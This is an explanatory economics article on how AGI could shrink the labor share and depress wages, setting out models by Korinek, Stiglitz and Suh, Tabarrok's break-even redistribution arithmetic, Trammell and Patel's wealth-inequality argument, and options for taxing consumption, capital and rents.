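# How to share income if AGI diminishes the role of labor

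## What is the problem, and why might wages fall while output rises?

Most households live on wages. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of US national income, according to the starting figure in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Economists call this fraction the labor share. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital, meaning assets that produce income, such as buildings, machines, computer chips and company shares. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do any cognitive work a person can do, could greatly increase the capital share, because when a machine takes over a job, the machine's owner collects the income the worker used to earn.

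In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek lists eight challenges that AGI would pose for economic policy, starting with income distribution. He argues that, if left to the market, the gains would go mainly to people who own capital and control the technology. The social insurance that might help everyone else is tied to work. Pensions follow decades of employment, unemployment benefits follow the loss of a job, and in many countries health cover comes with a job. People who lose out would therefore need income that does not depend on work.

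In this short passage, Korinek names universal basic income (UBI), regular cash paid to everyone whether or not they work, as an example of such a channel. He sets no amount and does not compare it with alternatives. He discusses moving taxes away from labor under the fourth challenge, on macroeconomic policy, and public ownership of AI assets in later work. He also assumes that AGI will arrive in the foreseeable future and that robots able to do any physical job will follow soon after.

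### Three production functions

Korinek bases the argument that wages might fall on three production functions, equations that relate an economy's inputs to its output. Y is total output, A is the level of technology, and F is the way the inputs combine.

Before the Industrial Revolution, the equation was Y = A F(T, L), where T is land and L is labor. Because land was fixed, each additional worker added less output, and population grew until that additional output was only just enough to keep a person alive. Industry changed the equation to Y = A F(K, L), where K is capital. Investors could build capital faster than the population could grow, so labor became the bottleneck. Output in the advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it.

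With AGI and capable robots, the equation becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machines (AI computing power and robots). An employer will pay no more for an extra hour of work than that hour adds to output (its marginal product). Because L and M are added together, an hour of machine work adds the same amount to output as an hour of human work, so no employer pays a person more than the rent on a machine that does the same job. Investors build more machines as long as that rent more than covers the cost of building and running them. If K stays fixed, each hour of work, human or machine, then has less capital to work with and adds less to output, so the rent falls and the wage falls with it.

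Wages stop falling when the machine's rent just covers its cost plus a normal return on the investment. If that rent is $3 for an hour's worth of bookkeeping, a human bookkeeper can still earn $3 an hour, which is less than most people could live on.

Korinek had already worked out who gains from the fall with Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assume that doubling every input doubles output. Leaving A aside, payments to labor and capital then add up to the whole of output:

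(L + M)·F_L + K·F_K = F

Here F_L and F_K are the marginal products of labor and capital. Now add one machine. Differentiating both sides with respect to M and cancelling leaves:

(L + M)·F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

The first term is the income that existing labor, human and machine, loses through lower pay per hour. The second is the income that owners of existing capital gain. The two cancel exactly, so the new machine adds its own product to the economy and also moves income from workers to capital owners, who have done nothing to earn it.

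This result holds K fixed. Over time, investors add to K as well, which makes the case for falling wages weaker than the 2024 paper suggests. If K grows in step with L + M, the wage may not change, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge. The labor share still heads to zero, because machines do an ever larger part of the work. Better technology (a higher A) would raise the wage. The assumption that machines replace labor one for one leads more or less directly to a falling labor share, but wages fall only if machines also arrive faster than the capital they work with, or if the owners of a scarce resource, such as land, absorb the gains.

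In Korinek's newer model, AI can raise the average wage while lowering labor's share of income. Korinek and colleagues simulate three paths to 2030, and on the most extreme of them AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent, yet the average wage ends 9.7 percent above where it would have been without AI. Cognitive jobs pay 11.5 percent less than they otherwise would, while all other jobs pay 33.6 percent more. Those other jobs are shielded because the model leaves out advances in robotics. When they rerun the same path with a capital stock that expands more slowly, the average wage ends 9.2 percent below its no-AI level.

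### Four simulated transitions

Machines would take over different tasks at different times. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. A frontier moves up the ranking at an exponential rate. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier. Output needs all the tasks, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

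Let Φ be the fraction of tasks below the frontier. As long as capital per worker, K/L, is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), people do only the work that machines cannot, labor is scarce, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. When Φ/(1 − Φ) exceeds K/L, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and every worker earns what a unit of capital earns (w = R = A). Automation therefore raises wages at first, by making the economy more productive, but later lowers them. The fall can be abrupt. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, total wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 percent. Saving and investment counter the drop by increasing K, which raises the value of Φ at which it occurs.

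The two economists run this race between automation and investment four times.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Output grows about 2 percent a year and wages rise roughly in step |
| Full automation in 20 years | Every task | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up; growth reaches 18 percent a year |
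| Full automation in 5 years | Every task | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left to people | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

These are worked examples from 2024, not forecasts. The 5 and 20 years come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who offered that range for AGI in 2023 "without much confidence". The 18 percent follows from the model's parameters. Long-run growth equals (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is now the output of a unit of capital, ρ is people's impatience, δ is depreciation and η measures their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. With the values the economists chose, that is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18, and a lower A would give slower growth. A also sets the floor under wages. With the model's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4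 to 0.5, so "collapse" here means a pay cut of nearly two thirds rather than a fall to zero.

Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and fall to the return on capital by year 25. When they let AI speed up research, productivity (A) grows and wages rise again after a collapse. They did not model both effects together, so the long-run direction of wages remains uncertain.

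### Comparative advantage

Wages could fall even if people keep a comparative advantage over machines in some kinds of work. Some economists think this worry rests on an elementary mistake, because countries that are worse at making everything still gain from trade by specializing in what they give up least to produce, and people could do the same with machines. Korinek, who cites the economics writer Noah Smith for this view, replies that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but doesn't determine how large the gain is or how it changes. What an hour of human work buys (the terms of trade) can get much worse. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines, but engines destroyed most of horses' economic value.

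For example, suppose a person can write 1 report or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals. The machine gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report, so the person should cook and can trade an hour's meals for up to 10 reports. Then the machine improves and can cook 500 meals an hour. It now gives up only a fifth of a report per meal, so the person can trade an hour's meals for at most 2 reports. The person still does better by cooking than by writing, and trade still benefits both sides, but the most the person can earn in an hour, measured in reports, has fallen by 80 percent. Meals also become cheaper, so how much the person loses depends on what else they have to buy. Korinek thinks housing, energy and food may well become more expensive relative to wages.

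Korinek said more plainly in an interview, Pethokoukis's *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022), that people could still find work, but that nothing in the theory ensures they could make a living from it. That seems right, so comparative advantage does not guarantee that people can live on their wages, but this does not show that wages will fall. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the same theory to reach a more optimistic view. In the simplest models, wages rise because human bodies work as well as before and machines will not outperform people by the same proportion at every task. The essay concedes that wages could also fall to zero.

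### The work that would remain

Writing L + M treats every human hour as replaceable, which Korinek does not think is quite true. He gives eight reasons why people would still find some work. He expects four to fade: machines take time to build and install, many jobs depend on know-how that nobody has written down, clients distrust machines, and the law reserves posts such as judge or company officer for natural persons. The other four may last longer. Parents and patients may want a childminder or therapist whose sympathy is real, audiences may want to watch human athletes and dancers, and believers may want human clergy. People may also have to judge whether AI systems still act on human values. Korinek expects machines to take over some of this work too, and human work to shrink a great deal in the long run.

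Society could choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as priest or judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep labor scarce, so wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything. But when they slow automation to the pace that is best for wages, the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

Forethought argues against the idea that ordinary consumer demand could have the same effect without a rule to enforce it, but first gives an example in which it would. Let people's satisfaction be u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is machine-made goods and L is services that people value because a human provides them. The first unit of machine goods is worth ten times the first unit of human service, but the supply of machine goods keeps growing while human hours stay limited. Once K is large, each doubling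 of K cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, so total spending on machine goods shrinks relative to spending on human services. The labor share climbs toward 100 percent, and nearly everyone ends up in a job something like a musician's.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt this. Other things would also stay scarce, such as minerals, unspoiled beaches and patented goods. Lawsuits and wars could absorb unlimited machine effort, because each side needs more than its opponent. Human services take time as well as money, so even a free concert isn't worth attending if it takes an evening away from something far better. And inventors keep finding new uses for whatever is plentiful. People like original Coca-Cola as much as ever, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept introducing other drinks.

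Most of this is argument by analogy. The strongest evidence in the essay is a 2023 study by the economist Hubmer, which found that richer Americans do spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, but that the US labor share fell anyway as new technology made capital more useful. That counts against the musicians' economy, although the study covers decades in which machines could do only part of the work. Human performance would also have to grow from a very small base, since wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of US output. Forethought concludes that demand for the human touch will probably slow the fall of the labor share without reversing it, and that seems more likely. Even a high labor share might not help most workers if a few stars collected most of it. Korinek and Suh find this result when workers in their model differ in skill, with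 a shrinking group earning ever more and everyone else earning what a machine does.

### The "small sliver"

Korinek argues that there is an obvious remedy if output soars while the value of work falls. Governments could take a "small sliver" of the additional output and give it to the people whose work has lost value. Everyone could then end up at least as well off as before, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The sliver may not be small, though. On the extreme path to 2030, Korinek and colleagues estimate that fully compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP.

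The older paper with Stiglitz, which became a book chapter in 2019, explains more carefully when the remedy works. New technology enlarges what an economy can produce, so the winners gain more in total than the losers lose. If moving money between them cost nothing, compensation would always be possible. In practice, taxes and transfers can discourage production, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that if this effect is large enough, the winners cannot fully compensate the losers. Workers would then be rational to oppose the technology. Market failures can also undermine the result, even when transfers are free. Their example is farm innovation in the early twentieth century, which lowered crop prices and rural incomes. Farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too.

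The two economists are fairly hopeful because much of the windfall would go to land and other things that nobody can produce more of, or to capital that investors had already built. Taxing those gains discourages nothing, provided the tax office can tell old capital from new. They are gloomier about what a government would actually do, and warn that in a political system dominated by money, innovators may use their growing wealth to resist paying tax.

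## Would growth be large enough to make up for a falling labor share?

Labor income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, so workers can earn more even as their share falls, if GDP grows enough. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this argument in the September 2026 Marginal Revolution post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, which summarizes his paper of the same name.

### Break-even shares

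Let s₀ be the labor share without AI, s₁ the share with it, and G the size of GDP with AI relative to its no-AI path. For every dollar of no-AI GDP, workers would have earned s₀, and with AI they earn s₁G. The two are equal when s₁ = s₀/G. If the labor share falls below that level, making workers as a group whole takes a transfer of

T = s₀/G − s₁

as a fraction of GDP.

Tabarrok looks ten years ahead. Without AI, GDP per person grows 2 percent a year and labor receives 60 percent of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, G is (1.05/1.02)^10, or about 1.34, and the break-even share is about 45 percent. The table shows the same calculation for slower and faster growth, and the transfer that workers would need if their share fell to 20 percent.

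| Growth with AI, per year | GDP after 10 years (no-AI path = 1) | Break-even labor share | Transfer if the labor share is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 1.16 | 52 percent | 32 percent of GDP |
| 5 percent | 1.34 | 45 percent | 25 percent of GDP |
| 10 percent | 2.13 | 28 percent | 8 percent of GDP |

A transfer of 32 percent of GDP would be larger than the whole US federal budget, which is a little under a quarter of GDP.

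Tabarrok applies the formula to three forecasts. A pessimist in the mold of the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to replace few tasks profitably, so growth is 2.1 percent, the labor share is 56.6 percent and the transfer is 2.7 percent of GDP. An optimist like Tabarrok expects AI to create new work for people too, so growth is 4.1 percent, the labor share is 51.4 percent and workers gain without any transfer. A techno-optimist in the mold of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects 10 percent growth and a labor share of 22.9 percent. Even then, the transfer is only 5.3 percent of GDP.

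Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labor share collapses while growth stays ordinary. This could happen if machines were only slightly cheaper than the people they replaced. If a firm replaces a $30 hour of work with a machine that does it for $29, workers lose $30 and the economy saves $1. If the machine costs $3, the economy saves $27. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines like the $29 one "so-so technologies". Bringing the labor share down to 20 percent would take an enormous amount of so-so automation, and AI able to do that much work would probably keep getting cheaper. The 32 percent transfer therefore seems the least likely of the three in the table, unless a shortage of something else, such as energy, limited output.

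### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and his co-authors derive growth and the labor share from the same model, rather than assuming each separately. Their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects. Some of the model's inputs come from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. But anyone can use an online tool to change the assumptions and see how the results change.

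Korinek and colleagues model the economy as a large set of tasks, each performed many times. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can affect by 2030, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity in each one. It also sets how often AI does the task outright instead of helping a worker, and how many new human tasks appear for each one AI takes over. Two other settings control how fast displaced workers find new jobs. AI can do or assist with tasks only in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work. As in Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks AI can't do become bottlenecks, so pay for them rises.

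| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labor share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
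| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6 percent | +1.4 percent | +0.5 percent |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1 percent | +18.9 percent | +81.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The economists did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario.

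In the extreme scenario, the labor share ends up almost exactly at Tabarrok's break-even level, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital collect nearly all of the extra output.

That near-tie depends heavily on how easily investors can add capital such as data centers, power plants and machines, and nobody has measured this well. The main scenarios assume that a 1 percent rise in the rent on capital leads investors to supply 3 percent more of it. If they supply only 1 percent more, GDP in the extreme scenario ends 21.3 percent above its no-AI path and the labor share falls to 41.2 percent. Total labor income (GDP times the labor share) is then about 17 percent below its no-AI level, and T is about 8 percent of GDP. If investors can add unlimited capital at an unchanged rent, GDP ends 43.3 percent above its no-AI path, the labor share is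 49.1 percent, and labor income is about 17 percent above its no-AI level.

Korinek and colleagues also describe a "so-so technology" scenario, which combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job losses and a slow supply of capital. GDP is then only 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, ran the model's code out to ten years. He found that workers as a group would need a transfer only in the modest scenario, where AI adds too little growth to offset even a small fall in their share. This supports his argument, but the model leaves out robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The omission matters more over ten years, because by then robots could be doing the manual jobs that displaced office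 workers move into.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect far less growth than the extreme scenario, even from very capable AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, among others, to forecast US growth in a rapid-progress scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050.

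*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the 69 economists put the chance of the rapid case at 14 percent on average. If it happens, their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 is 1 to 7 percent. They would also expect the fraction of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop. GDP would reach $54.7 trillion by then, 25 percent above the $43.7 trillion implied by their overall forecast. With G at 1.25, the break-even labor share is 48 percent, so on these numbers growth could make up for only a limited fall in the labor share.

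The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the 14 percent may already be too low. The growth forecast is less affected because it assumes the capabilities. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

The economists' reasons for expecting slow growth have different implications for wages. Some expect companies to adopt AI slowly, or human labor to remain a bottleneck. In both cases, workers would stay scarce and keep much of their share of income. Others point to shortages of energy, chips and data centers, which could slow growth without protecting jobs for long, since the owners of those scarce inputs would collect the gains.

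### Gains and losses among workers

Total labor income can hold steady while millions of workers lose income. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the combined pay of cognitive occupations ends 31 percent below its no-AI path, and everyone else's pay rises by nearly the same amount. Almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjusted instantly, only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. Keeping their income at its no-AI level would require the transfer of about 9 percent of GDP mentioned earlier, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has compensated workers for technological change on this scale, and that workers mostly went uncompensated after past shocks such as Chinese import competition.

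Tabarrok thinks this makes the adjustment look harder than it would be. Accountants can retire while young people train as nurses, so employment can shift without anyone changing careers. If a career lasts 40 years, about a quarter of workers retire in a decade. But at that rate only about 9 percent would retire between mid-2026 and 2030, when cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent in the extreme scenario. Tabarrok concedes that retirement would do little by then. He also argues that shifting taxes from labor to consumption would provide some of the compensation.

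His historical examples are less convincing. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020 as an emergency measure, and Britain made a one-time payment of about 5 percent of GDP to slaveowners when it abolished slavery. Displaced workers could need 9 percent every year. The slaveowners were also wealthy and had friends in Parliament, while displaced office workers may have less influence.

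Inequality can widen even if no worker loses. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is flat and capital income rises by 81 percent, so how a household fares depends on what it owns. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent hold no stocks, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is in real estate, mostly people's own homes, which do not become more productive when AI improves.

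### Wealth under full automation

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that full automation would make wealth inequality grow without limit. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote in 2013 that fortunes tend to grow faster than the rest of the economy because the rich save more and earn better returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, adding more machines without more workers is of little use, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and wages rise, which limits inequality. Once machines can do all the work, additional machines stay useful and no longer raise wages. If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, inequality would settle at a very high level.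 The Gini coefficient of income, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person receives all the income), might be about 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In practice, the rich would probably keep saving and earning more than everyone else. If one fortune grows at 8 percent a year and another at 6 percent, the ratio between them becomes about 2.5 times larger after 50 years and 6.5 times larger after 100. People without capital could not catch up by working. They may also be shut out of the best investments, because few people can buy shares in private companies, which now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

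Trammell and Patel propose a global, steeply progressive tax on capital, with special attention to large inheritances. The tax would have to be global because investors would otherwise build their machines wherever taxes were lowest. They admit that it would slow growth, and by more than it would today, but see essentially no other way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He agrees that AI could raise the capital share a lot, but thinks the labor share would approach zero only under extreme conditions, with either machines matching people perfectly at every task or capital growing without end relative to labor. Endless growth requires each new machine to earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want, however many machines already exist. AI hardware goes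 out of date quickly. If it loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, every new machine must earn 33 percent a year for that growth to continue indefinitely.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. With a 20 percent tax on capital income, they will invest only where capital earns at least 5 percent before tax. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A global tax would stop investors from moving abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it.

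Both sides may be right about different periods. Albrecht discusses the decades in which people still work alongside machines, while Trammell and Patel discuss what comes after. Albrecht's case against the tax also assumes that savers won't accept any lower return. If they would accept a somewhat lower one, as in the Anthropic Institute's main scenarios, owners would bear part of the tax.

Distribution would still be a problem even if labor's share of income didn't fall to zero. Albrecht thinks the capital share could settle at 70 or 80 percent. With 5 percent growth over ten years, Tabarrok's formula would then require a transfer of 15 to 25 percent of GDP.

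### The measured labor share

The US labor share had already fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent by the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The data series, which began in 1947, measures workers' compensation as a fraction of what nonfarm businesses produce (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

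By the Commerce Department's broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (the total income earned in the country) in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures differ because they cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently.

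Some economists doubt that labor's share has fallen over the long run. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one speaker cites research finding no decline when the share is measured under constant accounting rules. For example, statisticians now count spending on software and research as investment, which raises measured output and capital income but not pay. The effect grows as companies spend more on both.

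This could explain much of a slow decline over decades, but it is a less natural explanation for a drop of almost a full point in one quarter, when, as Crosby notes, corporate profits rose 9 percent. The drop also does not show that AI is responsible. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before companies began to use today's AI. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market as relatively muted so far.

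### Countries that own little AI

Tabarrok's arithmetic assumes that a government can tax the additional output. In many countries, jobs might disappear at home while the profits are earned abroad. Suppose a country earns much of its income from call centers, and its foreign clients switch to AI. If its labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent and its GDP does not grow, replacing workers' lost income would take 15 percent of GDP. If GDP ends up 10 percent below its no-AI path, it would take about 22 percent of that smaller GDP. People there could still benefit from cheap AI services, such as medical advice, but they would need income to buy everything else.

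Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones, because they had plenty of labor and could make it far more productive by importing machines and know-how. Trammell and Patel argue, following Korinek and Stiglitz, that this stops working once machines can replace that labor. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

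Compensation would therefore have to cross borders, and no institution moves money between states on anything like this scale. The United Nations' target for foreign aid is 0.7 percent of a donor's national income, and most donors give less. Trammell and Patel think a global capital tax would be very hard to achieve, and they call redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

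## What could governments tax once wages are a small part of income?

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. If wages shrink, governments lose that money just as more people need help. The article is the plain-language version of Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), in which Korinek and Lee Lockwood, also of the University of Virginia, work out what could replace taxes on work. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.)

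One paper divides the future into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still account for nearly all consumption. In the second, AI systems use up most of what the economy produces.

### The ceiling on labor taxes

A higher tax on wages takes more of each dollar of pay, but people respond by working less, so revenue peaks at some rate. Let a be the capital share of income and e the responsiveness of labor supply: when the part of their pay that workers keep falls by 1 percent, they work e percent less. Korinek and Lockwood find that revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/(1 + e(1 − a)). The most the tax can raise, as a share of output, is

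(1 − a)/(1 + e(1 − a))

The top of the fraction is the labor share, which is all there is to tax. The bottom allows for lost work. With e = 0.5, the ceiling drops quickly:

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most the tax can raise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 77 percent | 46 percent of output |
| 80 percent | 91 percent | 18 percent of output |
| 95 percent | 98 percent | 5 percent of output |

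US taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP in total. On these assumptions, labor taxes alone could not raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29 percent, even at a rate of nearly 90 percent. Growth could make up for both the lower labor share and the lower limit on labor tax revenue as a share of GDP. But inequality would probably be greater too, so Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to look for other revenue anyway.

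### Taxing consumption

For the first stage, they recommend a broad tax on what people spend. A consumption tax at a constant rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at rate t/(1 + t). For example, with a 25 percent consumption tax, $100 buys goods that cost $80 before tax, whether the $100 came from a paycheck or from selling shares. A 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth would also leave $80. As wages shrink, more of the revenue comes from wealth.

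A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, as long as the rate stays the same. Someone who invests the $100 at 5 percent and spends it a year later can buy $84 worth of goods, 5 percent more than if they had spent it right away.

A tax on the return itself, by contrast, leads people to save less, which leaves the economy with less capital. Suppose the normal return, meaning the return just high enough to make an investment worth its cost and risk, is 5 percent. A 20 percent tax reduces it to 4 percent, and the loss compounds. After 30 years the saver has 25 percent less than without the tax, while someone who spent the money at once has lost nothing. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes the normal return can always do better by replacing that tax with a higher consumption tax. If it also adjusts the tax on wages so that work pays as well as before,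 nobody ends up worse off.

The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning power stays constant through life. An unexpected increase in a consumption tax is also a tax on existing savings, which is easy to miss because of its name. Retirees who paid income tax on their wages would pay tax again when they spent their savings. People who expected a further increase would have a reason to spend early.

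If there were no labor income, a consumption tax could in principle remove almost all inequality in living standards, provided the government returned the revenue in equal payments. At a tax rate of 100 percent, half of each person's consumption would depend on their own wealth and half on average wealth. At 900 percent, only a tenth would depend on their own wealth. In practice, far lower rates would lead people to buy on the black market or do more for themselves at home, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all current US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

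Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a flat consumption tax burdens them more unless the government gives enough of the revenue back. The government could also tax each household's total spending, measured as income minus net saving, at rates that rise with the amount. But a billionaire who spends little would still pay little tax and keep whatever political influence the unspent fortune brings.

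### Taxing capital and rents

Once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit, the case against taxing the normal return weakens. A very small capital tax does almost no harm, because it changes saving only slightly, but it immediately moves money from large owners to everyone else. Korinek and Lockwood therefore find that the best rate is above zero, higher when ownership is more unequal and lower when savers respond more strongly to the tax. But they give capital taxes only a supporting role in the first stage, while Trammell and Patel would rely on them.

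They are much keener on taxing rent, which is income above what is needed to make an activity worthwhile. Suppose a data center must earn 7 percent to be worth building, but earns 20 percent because its owner has no serious competitor. The extra 13 points are rent. Even if the government taxed them at 90 percent, the owner would keep 8.3 percent, so the data center would still be worth building. Land is the classic source of rent. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy, as well as monopoly profits in AI.

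Tax offices can't directly see which part of a profit is rent, but a cash-flow tax can separate rent from the normal return on an investment. A company deducts the whole cost of an investment at once and later pays tax on everything the investment brings in. At a 40 percent rate, the deduction reduces the cost of a $100 investment to $60. If the investment pays back $107, the company keeps $64.20 after tax, still a 7 percent return on its $60. In effect, the tax falls only on returns above the normal one.

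For this to work, the government must also refund companies for their losses, which is hard to administer. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and one pays back $12 million. The $11 million profit on the winner looks like rent, but the investor has made only 20 percent on the $10 million invested. A 50 percent tax on the winner, with no refund for the losers, would turn that gain into a 35 percent loss. Heavy taxes on AI windfalls could therefore discourage investment, even though a tax on true rent would not.

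### AI and the US federal debt

The tax treatment of capital also affects how much AI would help the US budget. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent after 30 years. It then adds four scenarios for AI progress, with government policy unchanged.

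| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 percent of GDP |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126 percent |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | 126 percent |
| 4 | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126 percent |

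In the first scenario, debt is therefore 39 points lower than projected, and in the others it is 49 points lower. The reduction is larger in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second, and GDP ends about 35 percent higher than it would without AI, but debt falls by the same amount in both. In the fourth scenario, all the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume is taxed at only about 15 percent. If that income went to both capital and labor within the top fifth and were taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 points, to below today's level.

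Even the smaller improvements may not happen. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so retirees would fall further behind workers. Congress has usually kept much of its other spending roughly stable relative to GDP, and Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain could be partly illusory. Their figures also include no new program for people who lose work. If the government borrowed 2 percent of GDP a year to fund one, and interest rates roughly matched the economy's growth rate, debt would be about 60 points higher after 30 years, which is more than the gain in any of the scenarios.

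Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes that the United States taxes capital lightly. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel rejects an estimate by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera that the tax rate is about 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel points out that a company pays 21 percent on its profits and its shareholders then pay up to 23.8 percent on what is left, for a combined top rate of roughly 40 percent.

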